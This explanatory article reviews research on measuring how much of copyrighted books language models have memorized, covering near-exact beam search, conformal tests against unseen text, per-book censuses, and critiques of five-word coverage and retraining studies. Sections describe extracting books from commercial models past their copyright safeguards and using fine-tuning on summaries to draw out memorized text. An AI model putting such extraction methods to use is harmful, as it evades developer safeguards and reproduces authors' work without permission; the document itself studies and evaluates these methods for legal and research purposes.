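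The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The researchers standardized some of the formatting of italics and ellipses, then compared the two texts word by word and got a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences they saw were in spacing, capital letters and other formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph. The researchers had tried only a handful of settings before the extraction worked.

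The researchers supplied only a few characters of text and the chapter headings, so nearly all of the novel must have come from the model's weights. This disproves the claim that models can hold only scattered fragments or abstract statistics of the books they train on. However, the result is for one book and one model, chosen because so much of the book was recovered, and the researchers describe it as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

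### Near-exact copies

A reader would call that output a copy of the novel, but an exact test would reject any passage in which a space or a dash differed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a way to count such passages. They treat a 50-token continuation as a near match if at most five edits turn it into the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The number of edits needed is called the Levenshtein distance, written $d$ below. The near-exact probability is the total probability of all continuations within that distance:

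$$p_{\text{near}}=\sum_{v:\,d(v,y)\le 5}P(v\mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $y$ is the original continuation and $v$ runs over every possible 50-token continuation, including $y$ itself.

Llama 1 13B, for example, had a 14.3% probability, or about one in seven, of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, so the standard test counted the passage as a failure. When the researchers included the near matches they could find, the probability of producing the passage or a close variant was at least 71.6%.

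The sum has too many terms to calculate directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, and allowing five edits of any kind gives far more. A tester could instead sample many continuations and count the near matches, but if the probability of a near match is 0.1%, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

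Cooper and colleagues reduced the computation needed by adapting beam search. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each one with its 40 most likely next tokens. After 50 steps, it has up to 800 complete continuations and has calculated the exact probability of each. It discards those that need more than five edits to match the original text and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a minimum because the program may have dropped some near matches. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

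The method works because a memorized passage must consist mostly of the model's most likely tokens. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the most likely token at no more than nine positions. Each token that departs has a probability of at most 50%, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A search that follows only the most probable continuations is therefore likely to find those that reach 0.1%, although it can miss some.

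The researchers compared exact and near-exact tests on 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The table gives the share of passages that Cooper and colleagues extracted with each test:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test, in the top left cell, found less than a quarter of the passages that the most sensitive test found. The same tests gave rates close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so the looser matching was not simply counting ordinary prose as memorized.

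Exact matching can miss even very strong memorization. In tests of Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 overlapping passages failed the exact test but passed the near-exact one. For 1,289 of them, the exact probability was zero. In one such case, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-exact probability was 77.7%. The researchers suggest that models may learn several editions of a book with different punctuation and spelling, which would spread the probability over several versions. Such differences would hardly matter to a court comparing the two texts.

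Exact matching misses more memorized passages in larger models. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, only 76 passages from the novel failed the exact test but passed the near-exact one. Studies that rely on exact matching may therefore understate how much more large models memorize than small ones.

Five edits in 50 tokens can still change a passage's meaning. They could be just five commas, but they could also include a changed name and a missing "not". The method also cannot detect a close paraphrase, which may need dozens of edits even if it follows the original sentence by sentence.

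### Books from commercial models

Researchers can run these calculations on open-weight models because they have the weights. With a commercial model, an outsider can often only send prompts and read the replies. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage from each book and measured how much of the book appeared in the model's output. Their near-verbatim recall score counts only long stretches of nearly exact text, so common phrases do not add to it.

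The developers had built safeguards against the output of copyrighted text, but these did not always prevent extraction. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Ahmed and colleagues reported the following results from one run on each model:

| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
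| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Results for other books were mostly much lower. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, producing at least 94% of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain. The researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less.

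The table's scores can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported results from the settings that recovered the most text. They say they did not try to find the maximum for any model, and they make no claim about which model carries the most risk overall. GPT-4.1's score of 4% may be low mainly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Its weights could hold much more of the book.

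A high score is better evidence because it shows both that the model had memorized the book and that the product could output it. It doesn't show how often ordinary users receive such text.

The *Harry Potter* results include two similar figures that measure different things. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of 96.3% means that nearly all of the book lies in short passages, each of which the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing when given the text just before it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 95.8% is the share of the book that appeared in long stretches of output after a short opening. A coverage figure based on matches of only five words would measure something different from both.

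Results for commercial products can also go out of date quickly. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models in its Claude interface. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems. A court-appointed expert can download the same weights of an open-weight model years later and repeat the test, but may need the company to preserve and provide access to the old version of a commercial model.

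## Telling memory from predictability by testing text the model never saw

A capable model can produce text it never saw if the wording is common or the prompt gives it away, so extracting a passage does not by itself show that the model memorized it. In the earlier book study, researchers checked for this by running newer books through the same procedure, then used their judgement to choose a cautious threshold. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculate the threshold instead. They run the same test on training text and on comparable text the model never saw, and use the scores of the unseen text to set the threshold.

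### A match without a comparison

A deliberately absurd experiment shows why the comparison is necessary. Researchers asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the chatbot version of an open model, to repeat word for word the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries, which were included in the prompt. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after training ended, a difference well within sampling error. A tester who used only the entries from the training data could have reported a 70% extraction rate, even though the chatbot was just copying.

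The same mistake is harder to spot when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The first study of extraction from language models, in 2021, used short prompts to rule out plain repetition, but many of the passages it seemed to extract were still text that any good model would continue correctly, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that repeated the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope", and the model continued the pattern with high probability.

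With a matched comparison, a tester doesn't need a separate rule to exclude each kind of easy text, because anything that makes text easy to produce without memorization also raises the scores of the unseen text. In the repetition experiment, the two groups scored alike, so the result doesn't support any claim about memorization, although the model may well have memorized some of the entries.

A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however small. Cooper and Grimmelmann concluded that the probability of a near-exact copy must be high enough to rule out coincidence. A matched comparison with text the model never saw lets a tester work out how high that probability must be for a particular model and kind of text.

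### Setting the threshold

The procedure is a *conformal test*, a statistical method that depends only on how a new result ranks among earlier ones. It has four steps:

1. The tester chooses controls, which are passages the model never saw. They should come from the same kind of source as the passages under test and have the same format and length.
2. The tester computes a score for each control, usually its generation probability, with the same model, sampling settings and type of prompt throughout.
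3. The tester ranks the control scores and reads off the threshold for a false-positive rate chosen in advance.
4. The tester scores the passage in question, called the candidate. If its score is above the threshold, the tester claims that the model memorized it. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

The candidate's rank gives a p-value, a standard measure of how surprising a result would be if nothing unusual were going on. For a candidate $s$ and controls $W_1$ to $W_N$, it is

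$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls with } \text{score}(W_i)\ge \text{score}(s)}{N+1}$$

This is the fraction of all $N+1$ scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. A small value means hardly any unseen text scored as high.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called *exchangeability*. If the model had never seen the candidate either, shuffling its score with the control scores should make no statistical difference. The candidate would then be equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of landing in the top $K$ places would be $K/(N+1)$. This holds for any distribution of scores.

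Suppose the tester has 5,000 controls and wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. Multiplying 5,001 by 0.001 and rounding down gives 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. A candidate passes only if it scores strictly above that threshold. At most four controls can then score as high as the candidate or higher, so its p-value is at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

With 5,000 controls, the lowest rate a tester can certify is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, and the candidate must beat every control to reach it. Certifying a rate of one in a million would require 999,999 controls.

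The certified rate of 0.1% is an average over all the sets of 5,000 controls that a tester might have drawn, so the true rate for any particular set may be higher or lower. If the controls are independent random draws, the true rate is between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of sets, and above 0.1% for 44% of them. An expert witness who wants 95% confidence about the controls actually used should quote an upper limit of 0.18%.

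The guarantee also covers only one passage at a time. Someone who tested 5,000 passages the model had never seen would expect about five false positives at the 0.1% setting. The simplest correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but with 5,000 controls it allows a tester to check only 250 candidate passages. Other corrections limit the share of a tester's claims that are false. Cooper and colleagues discuss these but do not apply them.

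### Wikipedia passages of 10 and 50 tokens

The researchers tried the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, without the chatbot training. Its developers have published the training data, so there was no doubt about what the model had seen. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the continuation was either 10 or 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues obtained these results:

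| Measurement | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 95% | 0.0009% |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With greedy decoding, a passage either matches or it doesn't, so the tester has no threshold to adjust. The false-positive floor is the lowest false-positive rate the tester can certify using the controls, and it depends on how many of them the model completed. At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages. Predictability alone would therefore produce roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction, though the comparison can't show which passages make up that quarter. At 50 tokens, the floor is close to zero, and the only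 control the model completed turned out to contain older text.

With generation probabilities, the threshold can change with the length of the passage. Ten tokens of ordinary prose are often easy to predict, so a 10-token passage counts as evidence of memorization only if the model is at least 95% likely to produce it. For 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough, which is around a hundred times lower than the 0.1% minimum in the book study by Cooper and colleagues.

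The last row of the table gives what the researchers call the *calibrated memorization rate*:

$$\hat M=\hat G-\alpha_N$$

Here $\hat G$ is the share of training passages above the threshold, and $\alpha_N$ is the certified false-positive rate. The model completed 10-token passages ten times as often as 50-token ones, yet the longer passages gave more than twice as much evidence of memorization. If the controls match well, this rate is a lower limit on the share of passages the model has memorized.

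The chance that a flagged passage was not memorized can be much higher than the test's 0.1% false-positive rate. About 2.74% of the 50-token training passages scored above the threshold, and 0.1% would be expected to do so through predictability alone, so predictability may explain about one flagged passage in 27. For 10-token passages, the share is about one in 12. If the model had memorized none of the passages, every flag would be a false positive. A court that heard only the 0.1% figure could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence that a particular passage was memorized.

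The test can also separate the effect of a model's size on memorization from its effect on prediction in general. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2, using the same target false-positive rate, to remove the advantage of better prediction. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate was 7.6% for the model with 7 billion weights, 9.1% for 13 billion and 11.4% for 32 billion. At 0.1%, the smallest model still had the lowest rate, but the other two both had rates of about 3.7%.

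Even though the training data was public, twelve of the 5,000 control passages from 2024 contained text from before the end of training, and ten of those had the highest scores of all. At the strictest setting, where a candidate has to beat every control, these twelve obscured most of the memorization the test could detect, and removing them raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Four books and their later companions

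A rightholder usually wants to know about one book, not the average for a large collection. To test a single book, the researchers used a *census*, which scores every passage in it and compares the results with those from one control book. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3 that were in its training data. They paired each with a control book by the same author, published after December 2023, when the training data ends. In the Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins pairs, both books belong to the same series, so they share characters and parts of the plot.

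Each pair consisted of a book the model was trained on and a later book by the same author that it was not trained on. The researchers scored both in overlapping 100-token passages, or windows, as in the previous study of books. They rounded the highest score in the later book up to the next power of ten, and counted a passage in the earlier book as memorized if it scored above that threshold.

Quotations in the control books would have distorted this threshold. Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also contains lines from *The Hunger Games*. The model could have memorized both, and a single famous line can have a probability close to 100%. The researchers therefore had the AI model Claude search the web for earlier sources of the highest-scoring passages in each control book, one passage at a time. They removed reused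 passages only after a person had checked each one, and they removed nothing from the training books.

Cooper and colleagues found the following:

| Book in the training data | Later control book | Threshold | Share of the book memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
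| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Almost none |

The two Joseph Finder books in the last pair had nearly indistinguishable scores, and only one window of *Killer Instinct* was above the threshold. Coverage for the other three books was far higher than the 10% to 14% the earlier study found with its 0.1% minimum.

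A probability of $10^{-21}$ can be evidence of memorization because it is the product of 50 token probabilities, which corresponds to an average of about 38% per token. Writers usually have many reasonable words to choose from, so a model that has never seen a novel will rarely give a 50-token passage from it a probability that high. In *The Secret of Secrets*, which the model had not seen, no passage reached that probability apart from the quotations.

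Passages just above the threshold are the weakest evidence. To see how much the results depended on them, the researchers raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000. Coverage fell to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The exact threshold therefore affects the percentages but not the general finding for these three books.

Removing quotations from only one side of each pair also affects what the percentages mean. The training books kept theirs, so their coverage can include lines from other authors that the model memorized elsewhere. Counting those lines is reasonable when measuring how much of a book's text is in the weights, but a court would have to subtract them before treating the figure as a share of the author's own expression. The researchers also chose what to remove after seeing which passages scored highest,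 and each removal could only lower the threshold. They required a verified earlier source for every removed passage, which limits the room for bias, but the other side in a lawsuit would still want to see the list.

A threshold set for one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. The Wikipedia threshold for 50 tokens was millions of billions of times higher than the one for *The Da Vinci Code*. More than 10% of the Wikipedia controls had a probability above zero, so a threshold close to zero would flag about one in ten Wikipedia passages that the model had never seen.

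### Memorized text that nobody could extract

If a passage has a probability of $10^{-21}$, a user would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Researchers had often used the term *extractable memorization* for any memorized text that a test could detect through a model's output probabilities. Cooper and colleagues propose that a passage should meet two conditions before anyone uses the term:

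- Its score is above the threshold set by a matched comparison, so there is evidence that the model memorized it.
- A fixed procedure can generate it within a realistic number of attempts, with a probability close to 1.

As an example, the researchers used 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, which requires a passage to have a probability of at least 0.003% per attempt. In *The Da Vinci Code*, passages that meet both conditions cover 12.3% of the book, compared with the 68.5% that the model has memorized according to the test. For the other 56%, someone who samples 100,000 times from each prompt has less than a 95% chance of extracting a given passage.

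When the researchers also accepted passages within five token edits of the original, the extractable share rose to 18.7%, but the memorized share fell to 51.5%. The true memorized share can't fall, since every exact match is also a near match. The figure fell because the near-match calculation gives only a minimum, which at very low probabilities misses much of what the exact calculation captures.

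Text can also be extracted from a model without sampling, so the second condition allows other methods that take a similar amount of computation. The researchers ran the beam search from their near-match study, which produced lists of 800 continuations. Exact matches anywhere in these lists covered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code*, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably not have produced. But a user who didn't have the book could not tell which of the 800 continuations was right. Counting only the first continuation in each list reduced coverage to 6.1%.

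The budget of 100,000 attempts is an illustration, and no court or legislature has adopted it. A company might regard a few cents' worth of attempts as realistic, while a well-funded litigant could pay for millions. The budget matters because the two shares can support different legal arguments. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if it is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, the 12.3% is much more relevant than the 68.5%. A rule against retaining a work in any form could make the 68.5% relevant, even if no user would ever see most of the text.

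### When the controls do not match

If the model has seen some of the controls, the threshold is too high and the test misses memorized passages. The threshold can also be too low, producing false positives, if the controls are harder to predict than the candidate for reasons other than memorization. The certified rate does not cover these false positives, because it holds only for candidates that resemble the controls.

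Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that controls collected after the fact can never give a sound error rate for a commercial model. They discuss tests of whether a developer used a work, but several of their objections also apply to tests of memorization. Newer text mentions newer events and may differ in topic or style, so a model might predict it less accurately than older text even if it was trained on neither. Choosing controls from just after the training data's cutoff date reduces this difference. But developers sometimes add later data without changing the official date, and the newest candidate works may never have been in the training data.

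Published works also influence other writing in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have been trained on so many reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter. The same problem affects *The Hunger Games*, which people had discussed online for 15 years before Llama 3.1's training data ended, when *Sunrise on the Reaping* did not yet exist. Pairing books from one series reduces the problem, because they share a setting and some characters, but does not remove it.

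The Finder pair offers some reassurance that a gap in publication dates does not by itself produce apparent memorization, because *Killer Instinct* is 19 years older than its control and the scores hardly differed. The pair is less useful for judging the effect of fame, since a heavily discussed book differs from its control in more than age.

Another objection is that a model might predict one text unusually well without having trained on it, and testing other texts can't reveal this. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, this happens half the time for the text in question and never for any control, so the error rate estimated from the controls is zero when the real rate is 50%. The conformal guarantee accounts for such accidents, but only as an average over candidates chosen in the same way as the controls. Rightholders don't choose books at random, and many will sue over a book because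 they have already seen a model reproduce it.

Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of long, distinctive passages as sound evidence that a model trained on the text. A model without access to the text would almost never produce the right continuation, because so many others would be plausible. This reasoning applies to the part of *The Da Vinci Code* that a tester can generate from the model. The evidence for the rest of the 68.5% depends much more on how well *The Secret of Secrets* serves as a control.

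Some works have no matched control. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester would have to use other recent mysteries or a broad sample of English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept this if the tester reports it, because the substitute weakens the claim. With recent mysteries as the control, the tester can claim only that the model predicts the story better than it predicts recent mysteries in general, not better than it would predict unseen Conan Doyle. The ideal control would be the same model trained without the book. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with and without inserted passages to allow this kind of comparison.

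### No certified error rate for one book

The census does not provide a false-positive rate, even though a large book yields tens of thousands of windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, and even separate windows from one paragraph are related, so they are not exchangeable in the way the conformal test requires. The researchers set the threshold at or above the highest score in the cleaned control book, so no window in that book could exceed it. An expert therefore could not honestly tell a court that the method's error rate is zero, or that it is one divided by the number of windows.

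A tester could in principle certify a rate for whole books by giving each book a single score and treating it as one draw. With $N$ control books, the lowest possible rate would be $1/(N+1)$, so even a 5% rate would require 19 comparable books that the model had never seen. Few authors publish that many after a model's training ends. A tester could use books by other authors in the same genre, but they would match less closely.

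The coverage figures have no margin of error either, because the researchers scored every window rather than a sample. But a different control book by the same author could have set a different threshold and produced a different percentage.

### Passages below the threshold

Neither the conformal test nor the census limits how often a tester misses memorized text. A low score, like a failed extraction, does not show that the passage is absent from the weights. To measure how often memorized passages score too low, a tester would need a set of passages known to be memorized, including those that no prompt has yet brought out, and there is no general method for finding those.

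Lowering the false-positive rate raises the threshold, so the test misses more memorized text. Researchers who study memorization usually accept this because they consider a false claim of memorization more harmful than a missed one. A court might weigh the two errors differently, particularly in a civil case, where the claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

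A failed extraction may reveal little about whether a model has memorized a work. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data, and tried prompts of various lengths. The model wrote a plausible story in a similar voice and supplied the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt, but none of its output closely followed the book. The model had evidently learned something about the novel, perhaps from reviews, but the experiment can't show whether it had also memorized passages that these prompts did not bring out.

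With 50-token prompts, the census found almost no evidence of memorization for *Killer Instinct*, but longer prompts might bring out more, as they did for *Beloved*. A rightholder can use a score well above a good threshold as evidence that a model has memorized a passage, but a developer that has to prove its model contains no part of a book cannot do so with a low score.

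## Disputes over short matches and over text reproduced without training on it

Extraction tests usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, and many researchers treat a distinctive match of that length as strong evidence that the model trained on the text. One recent paper challenges the 50-token minimum by counting much shorter matches, and reports that commercial models can reproduce most of some novels. Another shows that a model can complete a passage word for word after researchers have deleted that passage from its training data, so even a long, distinctive match may be weaker evidence of training than it seems.

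### Coverage from five-word matches

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They first fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller set of texts that excluded the test books. They report that the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and that the longest word-for-word run in a single output exceeded 460 words.

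Several findings support their view that the books were already in the weights. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% on the same measure, and its longest run was 26 words. Coverage also rose when the fine-tuning texts and the test book had different authors, so the models were not just picking up one writer's style. All three models scored high on the same books. The researchers also searched two web collections of around four trillion tokens each for the longest matches. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact copy there, but only about 13% were missing when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, so the models could have learned many of these passages from the web.

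The percentages come from a measure called *book memorization coverage*, which works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o writes a summary of each, about half as long and in the same order.
2. The model under test receives the summary and writes 100 versions of the excerpt.
3. Software finds every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
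4. If five or more consecutive words of a run also appear in the prompt, the software removes them. It keeps the rest only if at least five consecutive words remain.
5. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall in at least one remaining run, from any of the outputs.

Suppose a novel contains this 15-word sentence: "On Sunday morning Marta walked down to the harbour to look for her missing brother." The summary in the prompt reads "On Sunday Marta searches the harbour for her missing brother." One output includes "It was raining when Marta walked down to the harbour and found it empty." Another includes "She had come to look for her missing brother, but nobody had seen him."

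The first output shares the six words "Marta walked down to the harbour" with the novel, and the second shares "to look for her missing brother". Neither run shares five consecutive words with the summary, so both count. Together they cover 12 of the 15 words in the sentence, or 80%. Because the 12 words are adjacent, the measure treats them as one continuous memorized block, although neither output contains more than six of them in a row.

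### Chance, the prompt and a missing comparison

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of these results, after people involved in current or planned lawsuits asked about using them as evidence. His first objection is that five-word matches are far too short. The usual minimum is about 37 words, and a good model will often write the same five ordinary words in a row as some novelist. The procedure also gives the model many chances to do so, because it generates 100 versions of every excerpt, or about 100 times the length of the book in total. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. The software also counts "don't" as two words, so some five-word matches actually have fewer than five words.

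Cooper found that 24 of the 243 results (one for each book and model) showed coverage of 20% to 51%, even though no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was based on. For example, Liu and colleagues report that Gemini's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* was 40.5%, but its longest such run was 19 words. GPT-4o's coverage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* was 60.8%, and its output included 117 runs of more than 20 words, the longest of them 225 words. The GPT-4o result is much better evidence of memorization than the Gemini result, but the coverage percentages barely reflect that difference.

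Another objection is *prompt leakage*, in which the prompt supplies the text that the model appears to have memorized. A detailed summary gives the model the names, the events, their order and some of the author's words. The software removes only exact overlaps of five words or more, so it misses text that the model assembled from shorter pieces. In the example above, a model that was not trained on the novel could have written both sentences about Marta from the summary alone.

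The researchers could have measured the effect of these problems by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. As Cooper points out, they instead varied the fine-tuning texts. When they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories, coverage was lower, and they described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4%, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper argues that the researchers cannot treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control and as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

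The other two models scored 28.2% and 20.3% on the same book after the same kind of fine-tuning, with runs of up to 64 and 90 words. Runs that long probably reflect memorization. The book may well have been in those models' training data, so the experiment can't provide a clean estimate of false positives for them.

Cooper accepts much of the paper. He regards the runs of hundreds of words as genuine extraction, because no model could produce 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary by luck. He also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization, and notes that earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to extract parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. He allows that short matches could support a claim about a whole book if the researchers had calibrated them against text the model never saw.

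### What the revised paper adds

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds checks that bear on these objections, but it does not cite Cooper's critique. Its authors do not appear to have published a separate reply.

In one check, the researchers estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing each of 30 books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for the same 30 books and the outputs meant to reproduce them. Common phrases alone could therefore account for almost a third of the average score for these books, but probably not for all of it.

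This control does not test for prompt leakage, because the models wrote the unrelated outputs from summaries of other books, with other characters, places and events. A summary of *Never Let Me Go* can help a model match the novel in ways that those summaries can't.

To address leakage, the researchers measured how closely each summary resembled its excerpt and compared this with the longest match each model produced. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, they found almost no correlation. This is good evidence that the long runs do not come from the summaries, but Cooper had already accepted those runs. It is much weaker evidence about five-word matches, because the researchers used only the longest match for each pair. A correlation can also miss an effect that all the summaries share, and the summaries contained on average 57% of the proper nouns in their excerpts.

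The three models tend to match the same words in the same books. The researchers attribute this mainly to shared training data, but it could also arise because all three worked from the same summaries, and because phrases that are easy for one model to guess are usually easy for the others.

The 85–90% figure therefore does not reliably measure how much of a book a model has memorized. The true share could be much lower, or for some books close to that, since Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel in a much stricter test. A rightholder would have a stronger case with a list of the long runs, giving the length of each and its location in the book. Even a few dozen could matter to a claim about the weights, and the other side could not dismiss them as common phrases.

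### Passages removed from the training data

The second challenge comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The team asked whether a model would still complete a passage if they removed it from the training data. Testing this requires retraining the model, which researchers can't normally do with a commercial one, so the team built its own models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights.

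The researchers trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether greedy decoding gave exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to about 40% of them.

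If a model can complete text that its developers deliberately left out of its training data, completing a text cannot by itself prove that the model was trained on it. A developer facing a claim based on extraction could cite this experiment and add that a search of its own files found no copy of the passage.

The experiment also explains most of these completions in a way that weakens that defence. The researchers searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the deleted passages, and found near-duplicates of every passage they checked. Many of the passages came from standard web pages on which only a detail or two changes. A genealogy site, for instance, used the same wording for every surname, so deleting the page about one family left many almost identical pages about others in the training data.

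The researchers then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed about 31% of the training set, and the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having memorized them. The researchers found no case in which a model produced distinctive text that it had never seen in some form.

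They also showed how someone could exploit a narrow definition of training data. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article, and fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they randomly replaced about half the tokens in every copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could then reproduce the original, although a search of the fine-tuning data for long sequences from the original would have found nothing.

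These results give good reason to distrust a developer's claim that a text was absent from the training data if the developer searched only for exact copies, but less reason to distrust long extractions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count near-duplicates as members of the training data, so by their definition the retrained models had seen many of the deleted passages. The 25-token continuations were also only half the usual length, and standard wording is common among passages that models complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) applied the same test to a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, and many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

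A distinctive passage of several hundred words from a novel, by contrast, has few near-duplicates apart from copies and quotations of the novel itself. The experiment includes no example of a model producing such a passage without having seen it in some form, but the models were small, and larger ones are probably better at reconstructing a text from fragments. Extracting such a passage is still strong evidence that the author's words reached the training data by some route, though not that the developer copied the complete book.

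How a model learned a page hardly matters to what its weights retain. A model that learned the page from a dozen slightly different copies can contain it just as well as one that learned it from the original. The Roman numerals are a problem both for this question and for whether the model was trained on the text, because it may have neither seen nor stored that sequence. A matched comparison would normally prevent a tester from counting them as evidence.

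### Extraction and market substitution

Both disputes concern what a model has seen or stored. Market substitution is a separate matter, in which people use a copy in place of the original and the rightholder loses a sale or a licence fee. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* connects substitution to what a model has stored by suggesting that users could extract large parts of a work with little effort. It raises the question of why anyone would respect a paywall if an AI system can deliver the text.

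The book experiments are poor evidence for this. Repeating them requires the book, first to write the summaries and then to find out which words in the output come from it, because the matching runs are mixed with invented prose and spread over 100 versions of each excerpt, often out of order. Cooper therefore describes a "covered" book as a patchwork that makes sense only to someone who already has a copy.

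Cooper also objects that the paper does not report what the experiments cost. By his estimate, generating the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books would cost about $11,500, or around $140 per book, far more than the price of a novel. This argument is weaker than the one about needing the book, because the cost is high mainly due to the researchers generating 100 versions of every excerpt to measure coverage. At the same rates, generating one version of each excerpt would cost about $1.40 per book, though the output would contain less of the original text.

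Fine-tuning also limits what the results show about ordinary use, because it changes the model's weights and most customers use the unchanged model. But companies sell fine-tuning, and expanding a plot summary is a normal task for a writing assistant. Liu and colleagues warn that people who use fine-tuned models this way could unknowingly publish another author's sentences. That could be infringement even if no reader would accept the result as a substitute for the book.

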